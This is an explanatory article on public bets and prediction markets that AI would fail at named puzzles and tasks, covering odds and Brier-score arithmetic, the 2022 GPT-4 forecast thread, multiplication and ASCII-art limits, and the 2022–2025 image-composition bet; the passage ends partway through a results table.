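# Bets that AI would fail at named games and puzzles, and how they turned out

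## How a bet that AI will fail is made and scored

Since 2021, researchers, forecasters and online traders have put public odds on AI failing to do particular tasks by particular dates. The tasks include solving olympiad mathematics problems and grid puzzles, drawing a picture that matches a prompt, and finishing a video game. Some forecasts are wagers between two named people. Others are prices on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The doubter is the person, or the side of the market, that gives a high probability to AI missing the deadline.

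A forecast that AI will fail can be scored if it is public and gives a date, a named task, and odds or a probability. Few of the many claims that AI will never do something meet this standard. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, ends each edition with predictions and grades them a year later. Each prediction similarly names an event, a threshold and a deadline, and one that comes true after its deadline still counts as a miss. In 2023 the report predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked the prediction a miss a year later, though spending eventually passed that amount. By the same rule, someone who bets that AI won't solve a puzzle wins if AI solves it a month after the deadline.

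### From odds to a probability

Suppose a doubter offers 4:1 odds that no AI system will solve a certain puzzle by the end of next year. For every $1 the other side stakes, the doubter gains $1 if AI fails and loses $4 if it succeeds. If p is the probability of failure, the doubter's average gain is p − 4(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.8. The offer makes financial sense only to someone who thinks failure is at least 80% likely. This break-even figure is called the implied probability. For odds of a:1 on failure, it is a/(a + 1), so 12:1 implies 92.3% and 30:1 implies 96.8%.

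The same arithmetic applies to the real-money bet in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which concerns the economy rather than a puzzle. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill that US output per person would not grow by 15% within any single year through the end of 2033. The 4:1 odds imply a 20% probability of such growth.

Neither party has to believe the probability that the odds imply. At 4:1, which implies an 80% chance of failure, someone who is 97% sure the AI will fail would gladly bet against someone who thinks failure is 50% likely. The odds suggest only that the first person puts the chance of failure at 80% or more and the second at 80% or less. Even that may not hold for someone who bets as a hedge, as one party to *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* does, because a hedger may accept odds that belief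 alone would not justify.

Sometimes the optimist offers the long odds. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed a bet on ten tasks. Brundage staked $20,000 on AI succeeding, against $2,000 from Marcus. These stakes imply that Brundage thought success at least 91% likely, but only that Marcus thought failure had at least a one in eleven chance. Marcus and Brundage warn readers in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both men pledged to give their stakes to charity whatever happened, so the result decides only who picks the charity.

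### Reading a market price

On a prediction market, a "Yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of X cents implies a probability of X%, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. People who doubt the event will happen buy "No" shares. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* shows that, across a broad class of theoretical models, prices usually lie close to the traders' average belief.

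Those beliefs are well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. About one in ten events priced at 10 cents should occur. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested this on 353 million trades from Kalshi and Polymarket, two large exchanges, by fitting a line between the log-odds of the price and the log-odds of the outcome. A slope of 1 means that prices are spread out correctly, and a higher slope means that they are too close to 50%. The average slope rose from 0.99 in a contract's last hour to 1.32 more than a month before it closed. By itself, a slope of 1.32 implies that events priced at 10 cents happen about 5% of the time. If AI markets behave the same way, a long shot on AI success is overpriced when its contract is far from closing, and doubters are more likely to be right than the price suggests.

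Le's results may not apply to AI tasks, because none of the six categories, which run from sports to weather, covers them. The pattern near the deadline is also unsettled. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that calibration in the sports contracts it studied was excellent in the middle of a contract's life and deteriorated sharply as expiry approached. Many markets on AI tasks trade on Manifold, where the stakes are mostly play money. Because a price can move every hour, a market forecast here means the price on a stated day.

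### What a lost bet costs, and how little it proves

The usual yardstick for a set of probability forecasts is the Brier score. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives it as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Glenn Brier's original 1950 version runs from 0 to 2, so its scores for yes-or-no questions are twice as large.)

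A doubter who gives AI a 90% chance of failing gets a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it fails and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it succeeds, which is 81 times as large.

| Odds on failure | Implied probability of failure | Brier cost if AI fails | Brier cost if AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4:1 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 9:1 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 12:1 | 92.3% | 0.006 | 0.85 |
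| 30:1 | 96.8% | 0.001 | 0.94 |

If the same doubter makes ten such forecasts and loses one, the average score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09. One loss in ten is exactly what a 90% forecaster should expect, despite the poor score of 0.81 for that loss, and a doubter who never lost at 90% would have been too cautious. Even perfect knowledge of the chances would not improve the expected score. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives 0.09 as the expected score of a forecaster who knows that an event's true probability is 10%. For a coin toss, the figure is 0.25. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, and a doubter can get flattering scores by forecasting only on tasks that nobody expects AI to manage.

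A single lost bet proves little. If AI's true chance of failing is 90% on each of ten independent tasks, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at one or more and about a 7% chance of succeeding at three or more. But tasks set for AI are not independent. One new model can solve several puzzles in the same month, so losses cluster, and three of them may be no more evidence against the bettor than one.

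MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates how many questions it takes for a difference in skill to outweigh luck. His example compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with a rival who is ten percentage points off, on events that are really 50–50. The rival's error worsens their score by an average of 0.01 per question, while luck shifts it by about 0.1 on any one question. The effect of luck on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so the rival still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400. When an event has a 90% chance of happening and is forecast at 90%, luck shifts the score on that question by more, about 0.24.

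The Brier score also penalizes a wrong forecast made with near certainty, as many doubters' forecasts are, only modestly more than a less confident one. Against the same opposing stake, a loss at 30:1 costs seven and a half times as much money as a loss at 4:1, but the Brier penalty rises only from 0.64 to 0.94. MacKay discusses an alternative, the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who declares an event impossible and then sees it happen.

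Here, a surprise means that the AI succeeded by the deadline after the forecaster gave it a 25% chance or less. Any doubter who offers odds of 3:1 or longer against success and loses has been surprised. This also happens to well-calibrated forecasters, so the test is whether surprises occur more often than the stated probabilities imply.

### The system and the rules

Most of the systems in these bets are language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. The first public one was OpenAI's o1, in September 2024. To play a game, the model also needs a scaffold, which is software that feeds it inputs, keeps notes and carries out its actions. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes a run in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote an analysis,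 often several paragraphs long, before each input to the game. *On getting unstuck* attributes Claude's eventual victory in Pokémon Red partly to scaffolding, such as a tool for saving a screenshot to consult later.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated tries and more computing time. It can change who wins a bet. Before the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, traders on Manifold grew steadily more confident that it would solve the "Monty Fall" problem, a version of the Monty Hall puzzle in which the host opens a losing door by accident, so that switching doors no longer helps. GPT-4 got it wrong, and the traders who had bet on it lost. Under the post *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, one commenter mentioned reports of no correct answers in seven tries and none in ten. Another got the right answer every time by asking the model "are you sure?"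 and counting its second reply, so the result of a bet on this puzzle could depend on whether the rules allow that question.

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a bet or market ends in yes or no. They are part of the forecast, since its probability applies only to the event as the rules define it. For example, people bet that "AI" would be *Time* magazine's Person of the Year, and the magazine chose the "Architects of AI". Kalshi and Polymarket both ruled that this did not count as "AI". 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year* reports that people spent over $6 million on "AI" on Polymarket alone.

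Bets on games leave more room for argument. Manifold's *LLM agent is able to reliably beat Slay the Spire 2*, a market on a card game with a deadline at the end of 2027, required three consecutive wins and stood at 42%. One trader objected that an agent with a 10% win rate would meet that requirement if left running for weeks. At that rate, a streak of three takes about 1,100 games on average. The market's creator replied that "reliable" meant a better than 75% chance of a streak within two or three hours. If only three games fit in that time, the agent needs a win rate of about 91%. The creator also excluded repeated seeds (the numbers that fix a game's random layout) and starting prompts that tell the model which actions to take, and spelled out an existing ban on solvers, programs that directly evaluate a position. The creator did all this after trading had begun, so early and late buyers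 were betting on different events under the same title.

Help during a run is also contentious. The rules of Manifold's *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* allow general improvements to the system mid-run but forbid hints about the specific spot where the model is stuck.

Bets also differ on whether an AI must actually attempt the task. Manifold's *Will an LLM agent complete >50% of the lab tasks*, on a benchmark built from the factory-building game Factorio, counted only results on the benchmark's public leaderboard, where the best score at the outset was 21.9%. If a model could have passed 50% but nobody submitted it, the doubters would still have won. In Marcus and Brundage's bet, by contrast, the judges are to decide whether a task is feasible at modest cost, say $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no system has attempted it. This rule favours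 the optimist and leaves far more to the judges' discretion.

Bets also differ in who judges them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a staff member decides at Kalshi, while at Polymarket holders of a cryptocurrency vote, and the losing voters forfeit their stakes to the winners. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and advises readers to treat the partial verdicts with suspicion. It counts 33 of 69 predictions as full hits, or 48%, and half credit for 13 partial hits raises the figure to 57%. The growth bet leaves less to the judge's discretion, because its terms name one official data series, use a later and firmer estimate if the result falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, and refer disputes to a neutral arbiter.

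### Which bets people make, and which they retell

Public bets are a skewed sample of what people believe. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people are more likely to announce a view when they think others do not share it, which favours extreme views. A bet also requires two people who disagree enough that both expect to profit. A doubter who puts the chance of failure at 60% has no reason to offer odds of 30:1. If some doubters are too certain and others are not certain enough, those who are too certain will offer the longest odds, so doubters' bets can look overconfident even if doubters as a whole are well calibrated.

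The second distortion arises when people retell the bets. Someone who wins by betting on AI has a good story to write up, as in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. A doubter who wins can report only that AI could not do something and still cannot. Record-keepers have shown the same bias. AI Impacts describes a data set that listed Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor's wager on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 as a prediction by Kurzweil, who expected success, but not as one by Kapor, who did not. Surveys suffer less from this bias because people agree to answer before they see the questions. AI Impacts estimates that the resulting bias in forecasts of human-level AI is less than a decade, but that estimate cannot be applied to bets on puzzles.

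Timing biases the record in the same direction, because an AI success can end a bet on the day it happens, whereas a doubter usually has to wait for the deadline. In the growth bet, MacAskill's side collects as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter, while Moll cannot collect before early 2034.

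## What GPT-4 would not be able to do: a list from August 2022

In August 2022 a user of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, asked readers for the least impressive thing that GPT-4, OpenAI's next language model, would not be able to do. GPT-4 came out seven months later. Many of the answers in *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* include a probability, and people came back after the release to test them. Some used the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023. According to *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, that chatbot ran on GPT-4, so those tests count.

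The question is harder than it looks, because the task must be unimpressive and the forecaster must also be confident that the model will fail. A success would therefore be surprising, but not necessarily important. A companion thread, *What’s the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?*, gives reversing a long text as an example of a surprising but unimpressive feat.

The blog post *gpt-4 prediction* argues that the order in which models acquire abilities has little to do with how hard people find the tasks. GPT-3, the previous model, needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator. The post describes "Morse code" as a tempting answer to the question of what GPT-4 would not be able to do. It looked like a safe guess because no earlier GPT model could read Morse code.

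The table lists every answer about GPT-4 that came with a probability, plus the forecast on multiplication, which had none. ASCII art is pictures made of typed characters.

| GPT-4 will be unable to... | Stated chance of failure | What testers found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a short string of text | 65% | It reversed a 76-character sentence | Succeeded (conceded) |
| State today's date | 90%, cut to 80% | It gave the date, which OpenAI puts in the prompt | Succeeded (conceded) |
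| Explain how six-square pawn moves would change chess | 70% | It named easier promotion, close to one of the forecaster's sample answers | Disputed: probably succeeded, no ruling |
| Write limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | 4:1 (80%) | One limerick passed, but a larger batch did not scan reliably | Disputed: forecaster claimed the win |
| Read ASCII art | 85% | It was right "very roughly" 20% of the time | Disputed: mostly failed |
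| Solve an ASCII maze | 30:1 (96.8%) | The forecaster linked a trial, and nobody reported a solved maze | Disputed: probably failed, no ruling |
| Multiply five-digit numbers | None given | It failed when told to work step by step and succeeded with staged prompts | Disputed, and no odds to score |
| Beat the forecaster at chess | 12:1 (92.3%) | No game | Untested |
| Match a human beginner at a new board game | 90% | No game | Untested |
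| Play Battleship well / without illegal or wasted moves | Over 75% / over 50% | No game | Untested |
| Add up letter values over a page of text | Over 60% | No trial | Untested |
| Reliably count a word's occurrences beyond nine | Over 60% | Testers tried only a count of five | Untested |
| Match an expert at helping someone wire a car camera / open a Facebook account | 80% / 55% | One person tried the camera question on GPT-3 | Untested |
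| Offer useful ideas for improving AI (several claims) | 95% each | No trial | Untested |
| Complete text in under a second on a home gaming computer | Over 99% | A commenter pointed to Llama 7B, a different model | Untested |

### The two forecasts that their authors conceded

The forecaster who gave a 65% chance that GPT-4 would fail at reversing text had shown three attempts by GPT-3, which all broke down into invented words. On 9 March 2023, days before GPT-4's release, they repeated the forecast for strings of about 80 to 100 characters and said that success at 50 would not surprise them much. GPT-4 then correctly reversed a sentence about a cat being sick on new Nikes. Bing made two mistakes on the same sentence for one tester, while another tester got three correct answers out of three on earlier prompts. The forecaster counted the prediction as wrong, which was generous to GPT-4 because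 the forecast was about reversing text consistently and the testers had tried only a handful of strings.

The forecast about the date failed for a reason unrelated to the model's abilities. A commenter objected at once that Google's LaMDA could already look things up on the web and that OpenAI had explored the same idea, so the forecast amounted to a bet that OpenAI would skip an obviously useful feature. The forecaster lowered their confidence from 90% to 80%. OpenAI then solved the problem more simply, by writing the date into the hidden text that precedes each conversation. Someone else who had made the same forecast, without odds, had said beforehand that a success of this kind would be "totally uninteresting". It still counted against the forecast, which was only about whether the answer would be correct.

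### The forecasts that nobody settled

The 70% forecast was about whether GPT-4 could explain how chess would change if pawns could advance up to six squares on their first move, instead of the usual one or two. The forecaster gave examples of good answers, such as that a pawn with a clear path could promote to a queen immediately, and of bad ones, such as that pawns become more powerful. Bing's "creative" mode answered that pawns would reach the far side and promote much more easily, then gave fairly standard advice about pawn structure. That would pass with a lenient judge but might not with a strict one. One commenter had already got what they considered a good answer from GPT-3 by explaining in the prompt why a tautology would not do. If the rules allowed that kind of help, 70% was probably too high when it was posted.

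The same forecaster gave 90% to a harder claim, that no AI would beat a human at this variant within two years without having trained on it, but nobody tested this prediction.

The outcome of the limerick forecast depends on the word "reliably". The forecaster praised the first limerick that Bing produced, then ran a larger batch, judged that it did not scan reliably, and claimed the win. The forecast on ASCII art sets no threshold for success. A success rate of 20% looks more like failure than success, but it also contradicts a forecast of zero. The forecaster tested GPT-4 after the release and found it better than expected on very simple pictures and almost always wrong on complex ones. In *Does anyone know whether GPT-4 successfully generates ASCII art?*, a commenter pointed to discussion on Manifold suggesting that GPT-4 could not read words drawn in ASCII art.

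The forecaster who offered odds of 4:1, 12:1 and 30:1 wrote the most careful rules in the thread. For chess, anyone could write a program to turn the game so far into a prompt and GPT-4's reply into a move, provided the program did not cheat. For mazes, a program could call GPT-4 many times, as long as the logic that solved the maze "lived in GPT-4". The forecaster would have been "flabbergasted" if GPT-4 had solved a maze in a single step.

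Most of the confident forecasts were never tested. The closest evidence on new board games is a puzzle that one user posted after GPT-4's release. Four pebbles lie on a 2 × 2 grid, players take turns removing one pebble or two neighbouring ones, and whoever takes the last pebble wins. The second player can always win. If the first player takes one pebble, the second takes the one diagonally opposite, which leaves two pebbles that nobody can remove together. GPT-4 answered that the first player wins. It found the right answer only after the user told it to write out the full tree of possible moves, and it gave the wrong answer again when another user tried later. These errors are suggestive but don't settle the forecast, which was about playing a game as complex as chess against a human beginner.

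### Scoring the list

Only two of the forecasts with a probability have a clear outcome, and both wrongly predicted failure. Their Brier scores are 0.65² = 0.42 for the reversed string and 0.80² = 0.64 for the date. The average is 0.53, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. Using the original 90% for the date raises the average to 0.62. Only the date is a surprise in the sense used here, because the forecaster on strings gave a 35% chance of success.

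That average is unfair to the doubters. One correct answer can be enough for a concession, but failure is harder to establish because somebody can always propose a better prompt. Forecasts that were probably right therefore remain disputed. Adding the four disputed forecasts that have odds, and scoring each by its more likely outcome (success on the chess variant, failure on limericks, ASCII art and mazes), lowers the average over all six to 0.27. The next table shows how much this average depends on each verdict.

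| Verdict changed | Average Brier score over six forecasts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.27 |
| Chess variant counts as a failure | 0.20 |
| Limericks count as a success | 0.37 |
| ASCII art counts as a success | 0.39 |
| Maze counts as solved | 0.43 |
| All four | 0.58 |

Whether these forecasters did better than a coin toss thus depends on how one person would have graded a paragraph about pawns. Six forecasts are also far too few to separate skill from luck. A ruling on the multiplication forecast would not help, because the only probability anyone gave for it was one commenter's "relatively close to 50%", which would score about the same whether or not the forecast was right.

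### Tokens and missing working

Many of the tasks that gave GPT-4 trouble depend on the individual characters in a text or their position on the page, and many require a chain of intermediate results.

Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common strings of characters such as a short word, a piece of a longer one or a group of digits. The model receives each token as one unit and has to learn from its training data which letters the token contains. This makes spelling puzzles hard. One user in the thread asked GPT-4 for a word made from the letters of "Croatia" and got "Carotid", which needs a *d*. GPT-4 also offered "outlins", which is not a word, when asked for a seven-letter word from "solution".

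Tokenisation can damage the layout of ASCII art. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) gives the example of a vertical line made of one upright stroke per row. The tokeniser may join each stroke to the characters beside it, so the model does not receive a column of identical symbols. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) shows a small drawing of a dog that becomes 13 tokens and loses its vertical alignment. Its benchmark asks models to pick the subject of a drawing from a list of options. Models that received the drawings as text did better on small ones, where the identifying features are in neighbouring characters, and worse on large ones. Models that received the same drawings as images showed the opposite pattern, as one would expect if the text format hides the layout.

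The person who tested GPT-4 on ASCII art was not convinced that tokens fully explained its failures. GPT-4 could recognise line breaks, write text backwards and correctly describe details of a drawing while misidentifying the whole, so it seemed to be receiving the information in some form. Chong's own results also count against that explanation, because the models failed almost as badly when they received the art as images.

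The second difficulty is that a model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer immediately, the whole calculation must fit within that limit, but if it writes down intermediate results, it can read them back and build on them. Multiplication is hard to do immediately because the model writes the leading digits first, while the carries come from the right. The person who forecast failure on five-digit numbers predicted that the middle digits would be wrong. The middle digits are harder because the middle column adds up five small products and a carry, while the last digit depends on a single small multiplication and the first digits follow from a rough estimate of size.

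*why cant little chatty do math* (2023) describes this pattern in ChatGPT, which gave a long product with the right number of digits and the right digits at each end, but the wrong value. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), however, found that the models they tested often predicted the first digit correctly and with confidence but missed the last, even though finding the last digit takes only a one-digit multiplication. Supplying the correct earlier digits made the models' last digit more reliable.

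*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that working through the steps matters more for multiplication than how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning, though its tokenization presumably did not change. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) offers similar evidence from small models that had to answer directly. Llama 3, which packs up to three digits into a token, scored 25.0%, while Gemma 4, which gives every digit its own token, scored only 28.8%.

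Mazes combine both difficulties. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave small current models mazes either as a list of which cells connect or as a grid of characters. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80–86% of mazes between 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 from the lists and 16–34% from the grids. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost no 5 × 5 mazes in list form with a plain prompt, but 78% when told to reason first. The grids may be harder mainly because the model has to work out the connections itself, not because of tokenization. Each cell is in its own quotation marks, which should keep neighbouring cells from merging into one token.

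### How staged prompts rescued a multiplication

When asked, the forecaster said the multiplication forecast held even if the model wrote out its reasoning, and excluded only systems that could run a program. After the release, a tester asked GPT-4 to work out 12345 × 13579 step by step. It used long multiplication and got 167,461,605. The correct answer is 167,632,755, so the first three digits and the last were right and the five in between were wrong, as the forecaster had predicted. GPT-4 also labelled the first row of its working 5 × 12345 but wrote 111,105, which is 9 × 12345.

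Another user then got the right answer by splitting the job into three prompts, a method borrowed from a Reddit user:

1. Take each digit of 12345 in turn and multiply it by 13579, and write nothing else.
2. Check those products, correct any mistakes, and add four zeros to the first, three to the second, and so on down to none for the last.
3. Add the results one at a time, with a separate sentence for each addition.

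The arithmetic that these prompts call for is as follows.

| Digit | Digit × 13,579 | With zeros added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,579 | 135,790,000 | 135,790,000 |
| 2 | 27,158 | 27,158,000 | 162,948,000 |
| 3 | 40,737 | 4,073,700 | 167,021,700 |
| 4 | 54,316 | 543,160 | 167,564,860 |
| 5 | 67,895 | 67,895 | 167,632,755 |

No step requires more than a one-digit multiplication or the sum of two numbers, and every intermediate result is written down before the next step uses it. GPT-4 could evidently do all the parts. It had not, unaided, chosen a reliable procedure and stuck to it, and here the user supplied the procedure, the order of the steps and the instruction to check. Whether this refutes the forecast depends on how much of the process counts as GPT-4's own work. One correct product is also weak evidence of how often the method succeeds.

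Others tested how much help GPT-4 needed to multiply. *GPT-4 Multiplication Competition*, another LessWrong post, asked for the shortest prompt that would get GPT-4 to multiply six-digit numbers with over 75% accuracy. Its author found it odd that GPT-4 could write perfect code for multiplying large numbers but not carry out the method itself. One entry gave GPT-4 a worked example to copy, which split each number into two-digit blocks, multiplied the blocks in pairs and added the products. It seemed to work when someone tried it, but a shortened version failed. Bob (2023), in *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, used a long prompt that began with the whole one-digit multiplication table and got GPT-4 to multiply three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones. He had planned to mention the four-digit failure in his title, but dropped it when he realised he had shown only that his own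 prompt did not work.

### "A bird for being bad at swimming"

One commenter in the August 2022 thread thought nearly everyone had picked the wrong kind of task. The commenter argued that ordinary software handles arithmetic, games and ASCII art well, while language models are bad at them for structural reasons, so testing GPT-4 on them was like judging "a bird for being bad at swimming". The commenter preferred another answer in the thread, that GPT-4 would be unable to write a five-page story indistinguishable from published fiction, because a language model ought to be good at writing and a failure there would be meaningful.

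Someone replying to the multiplication contest made much the same complaint, comparing doing arithmetic with a language model to eating soup with a fork. The contest's author answered that people have no built-in multiplication algorithm either, but can multiply using a scratchpad.

Tools would have easily prevented some of the predicted failures. The two forecasters who doubted that GPT-4 could multiply or reverse strings both said that their forecasts would obviously fail if it could run a Python program. On ASCII art, a commenter suggested giving the model a tool that turns the text into an image and passes it to a vision system. People disagreed about whether success with tools should count. One person said that it would make the thread much less interesting, since everyone knows that software can play chess. Another replied that a model learning for itself when to consult a tool is no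 less legitimate than a person learning to look at a clock.

The objection is a good one about what the failures mean, but it does much less to excuse the forecasts. If a task is structurally unsuited to a model, failure should be easy to predict, yet the forecast about the reversed string was wrong. The structural argument also applies to a network that answers directly, whereas GPT-4's users could ask it to write out steps. Anyone relying on the argument has to say which system the forecast covers.

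### What still defeats models in 2026

ASCII art given as text was still very hard for AI models in the spring. Chong turned random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits into ASCII art and asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read them. None read a single string correctly. The test is harsher than the one in the 2022 forecast, because one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. Answers from the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, were on average 39% similar to the right string. GPT-5.2 took only about two seconds per answer, which suggests it did little reasoning. But more time may not have been enough. In a separate trial on a very simple example, Gemini 3 Pro worked for over 145 seconds at its highest setting and got one character right. Chong did not measure how well people do on these strings, though Jia and colleagues found that people recognised 98% of the drawings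 in their benchmark. Chong sees no fundamental obstacle and expects training on such examples to solve the problem eventually.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds that frontier models can't do five-digit multiplication without showing their working, although most models get over 90% of three-digit problems right. GPT-5 scored 97.8% when it could show its working, and Bolton and colleagues note that deployed models often use tools for large calculations. The 2022 forecast explicitly covered written reasoning, so it would be wrong today.

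The outcome of the forecast about counting words is less clear. The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* reports that current models still do not count reliably. This fits the forecast, but it does not show how a strong reasoning model would do on that exact task.

Small models still do badly on ASCII mazes, as the low scores on character grids in Li and colleagues' experiment show. Those scores somewhat understate what the models can do, because some mazes had several workable routes and only an exact match with the reference path counted. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), small models acting as agents did no better than a random walk on mazes of 5 × 4 cells or more, but the experiment did not include stronger models. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that models can reach high accuracy on mazes shown as pictures by copying the image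 into a grid of text and then trying paths one after another, though this takes thousands of tokens. The 30:1 forecast allowed unlimited calls to the model, so a strong model working in this way might well solve the forecast's maze now.

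## Five image prompts: the composition bet of 2022 to 2025

Most of the forecasts about GPT-4 were not settled because nobody had agreed on a test or a judge. In June 2022 two people made a bet about AI image models and agreed on both, but others argued about the result for most of the next three years.

The bet began when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to design stained glass with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new program for turning written prompts into pictures. In *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows*, he described asking for a stained glass window of a woman in a library with a raven that had a key in its mouth. DALL-E 2 drew libraries with windows in them, and no raven had a key. Alexander wrote that such problems were not inherent to AI art and that he expected them to go away with "a few months of future research".

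Alexander's *My Bet* quotes an objection from a commenter called Vitor, who argued that following such prompts takes an internal model of the world, and that the lack of one was "the very heart of the issue". Vitor thought a true solution was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet on it.

### The terms

On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model that either of them could get access to, and they would give it five prompts:

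1. Stained glass: a woman in a library has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer inside a cathedral holds a red basketball.

The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. It would pass a prompt if at least one picture was correct "in every particular", and Alexander needed three passes out of five. The loser would pay $100. If the two disagreed, the writer known as Gwern would decide.

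The stakes were equal, so the bet shows only that Vitor thought failure was at least as likely as success. Vitor never stated a probability, so the outcome can't count as a surprise in the sense used here, however confident the wording was.

A model passes a prompt if any of its ten pictures gets every detail right. Suppose it has the same chance, q, of getting each picture entirely right. Its chance of passing a prompt is then 1 − (1 − q)^10. If q is 6.7%, the model has a 50% chance of passing each prompt and an even chance of winning the bet. If q is 10%, it wins the bet 77% of the time.

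### What composition demands

Composition means building a whole out of parts in the right arrangement. *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (Marcus, 2022) gives the example of "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", which use the same words but should produce different pictures. To draw either one, a program has to attach each attribute to the right object and put the objects in the right relation to each other.

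One of Alexander's test prompts for DALL-E 2 described a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table. Four colours can be assigned to four objects in 24 ways, and only one is correct here. A program that registered only which words were in the prompt would match them correctly only by chance. Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI output, described DALL-E 2 as this kind of "bag-of-words" model. That is a little harsh, since Alexander noted in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that it put the sphere on top of the cube more often than chance would.

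When DALL-E 2 failed to follow the relations in a prompt, it tended to draw things that usually go together. Alexander asked for the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a reindeer, and DALL-E 2 dressed Brahe in red with a red and white cap, like Santa Claus. This habit made it fail the bet's prompts, most of which ask for something unusual. Bells normally hang from an animal's neck, people rather than foxes wear lipstick, and basketballs are orange. DALL-E 2 often put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox, so a picture could look roughly right and still fail the prompt.

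### Victory after three months

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won, based on results from four models. By his count, Google's Imagen passed three prompts. Parti, another Google model, passed two and got a third right only in its eleventh picture, one more than the bet allowed. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed none. Google had announced Imagen in May, so if Alexander was right, a model that could win the bet had probably existed before he and Vitor made the bet.

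The claim had several weaknesses. The terms called for a test on 1 June 2025, so an early success could not settle the bet, though it could show that Alexander was likely to win. Imagen also would not draw people, so Alexander replaced them with robots. He counted the basketball prompt as a success even though the robot's only resemblance to a farmer was a little hat, because he thought the swap had made the prompt harder. Alexander later wrote that both sides had agreed to the robots. In a comment under Astral Codex Ten's final post on the bet, Vitor denied this and complained of waking up to hundreds of comments about a bet that Alexander had declared over without asking.

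Surge AI then had ten paid raters judge each of Imagen's pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the best picture of the llama, because some did not think the globe on its rear was a bell. No picture for the other three prompts got majority approval.

Surge AI also showed raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. In the answers it published, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail, and people took the key for a cane, an umbrella or a donut. This is a good check on near misses, because people who know what a picture should contain can easily find it there. In another test, 20 raters compared Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's without knowing which was which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts, one of them only slightly, and DALL-E 2 on two. Alexander had credited Imagen with three successes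 and DALL-E 2 with none.

Alexander retracted his claim on 8 October 2022 and agreed to wait.

Marcus objected instead that even a fair score of three out of five would prove little. He compared it to flipping a coin five times, and pointed out that Alexander had tried several models and reported the best. The terms let Alexander choose the model, and the coin comparison overstates the odds of passing by chance, since a program drawing at random would almost never put lipstick on a fox. But with ten tries per prompt, a model that usually fails can still pass. Alexander replied that he had claimed only "some evidence" of progress, and he accepted that Marcus had a point about how much five examples can show.

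### From DALL-E 3 to Gwern's ruling

The table gives the main verdicts over the three years.

| Model and date | Judge | Raven | Cat | Llama | Fox | Basketball | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Alexander | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
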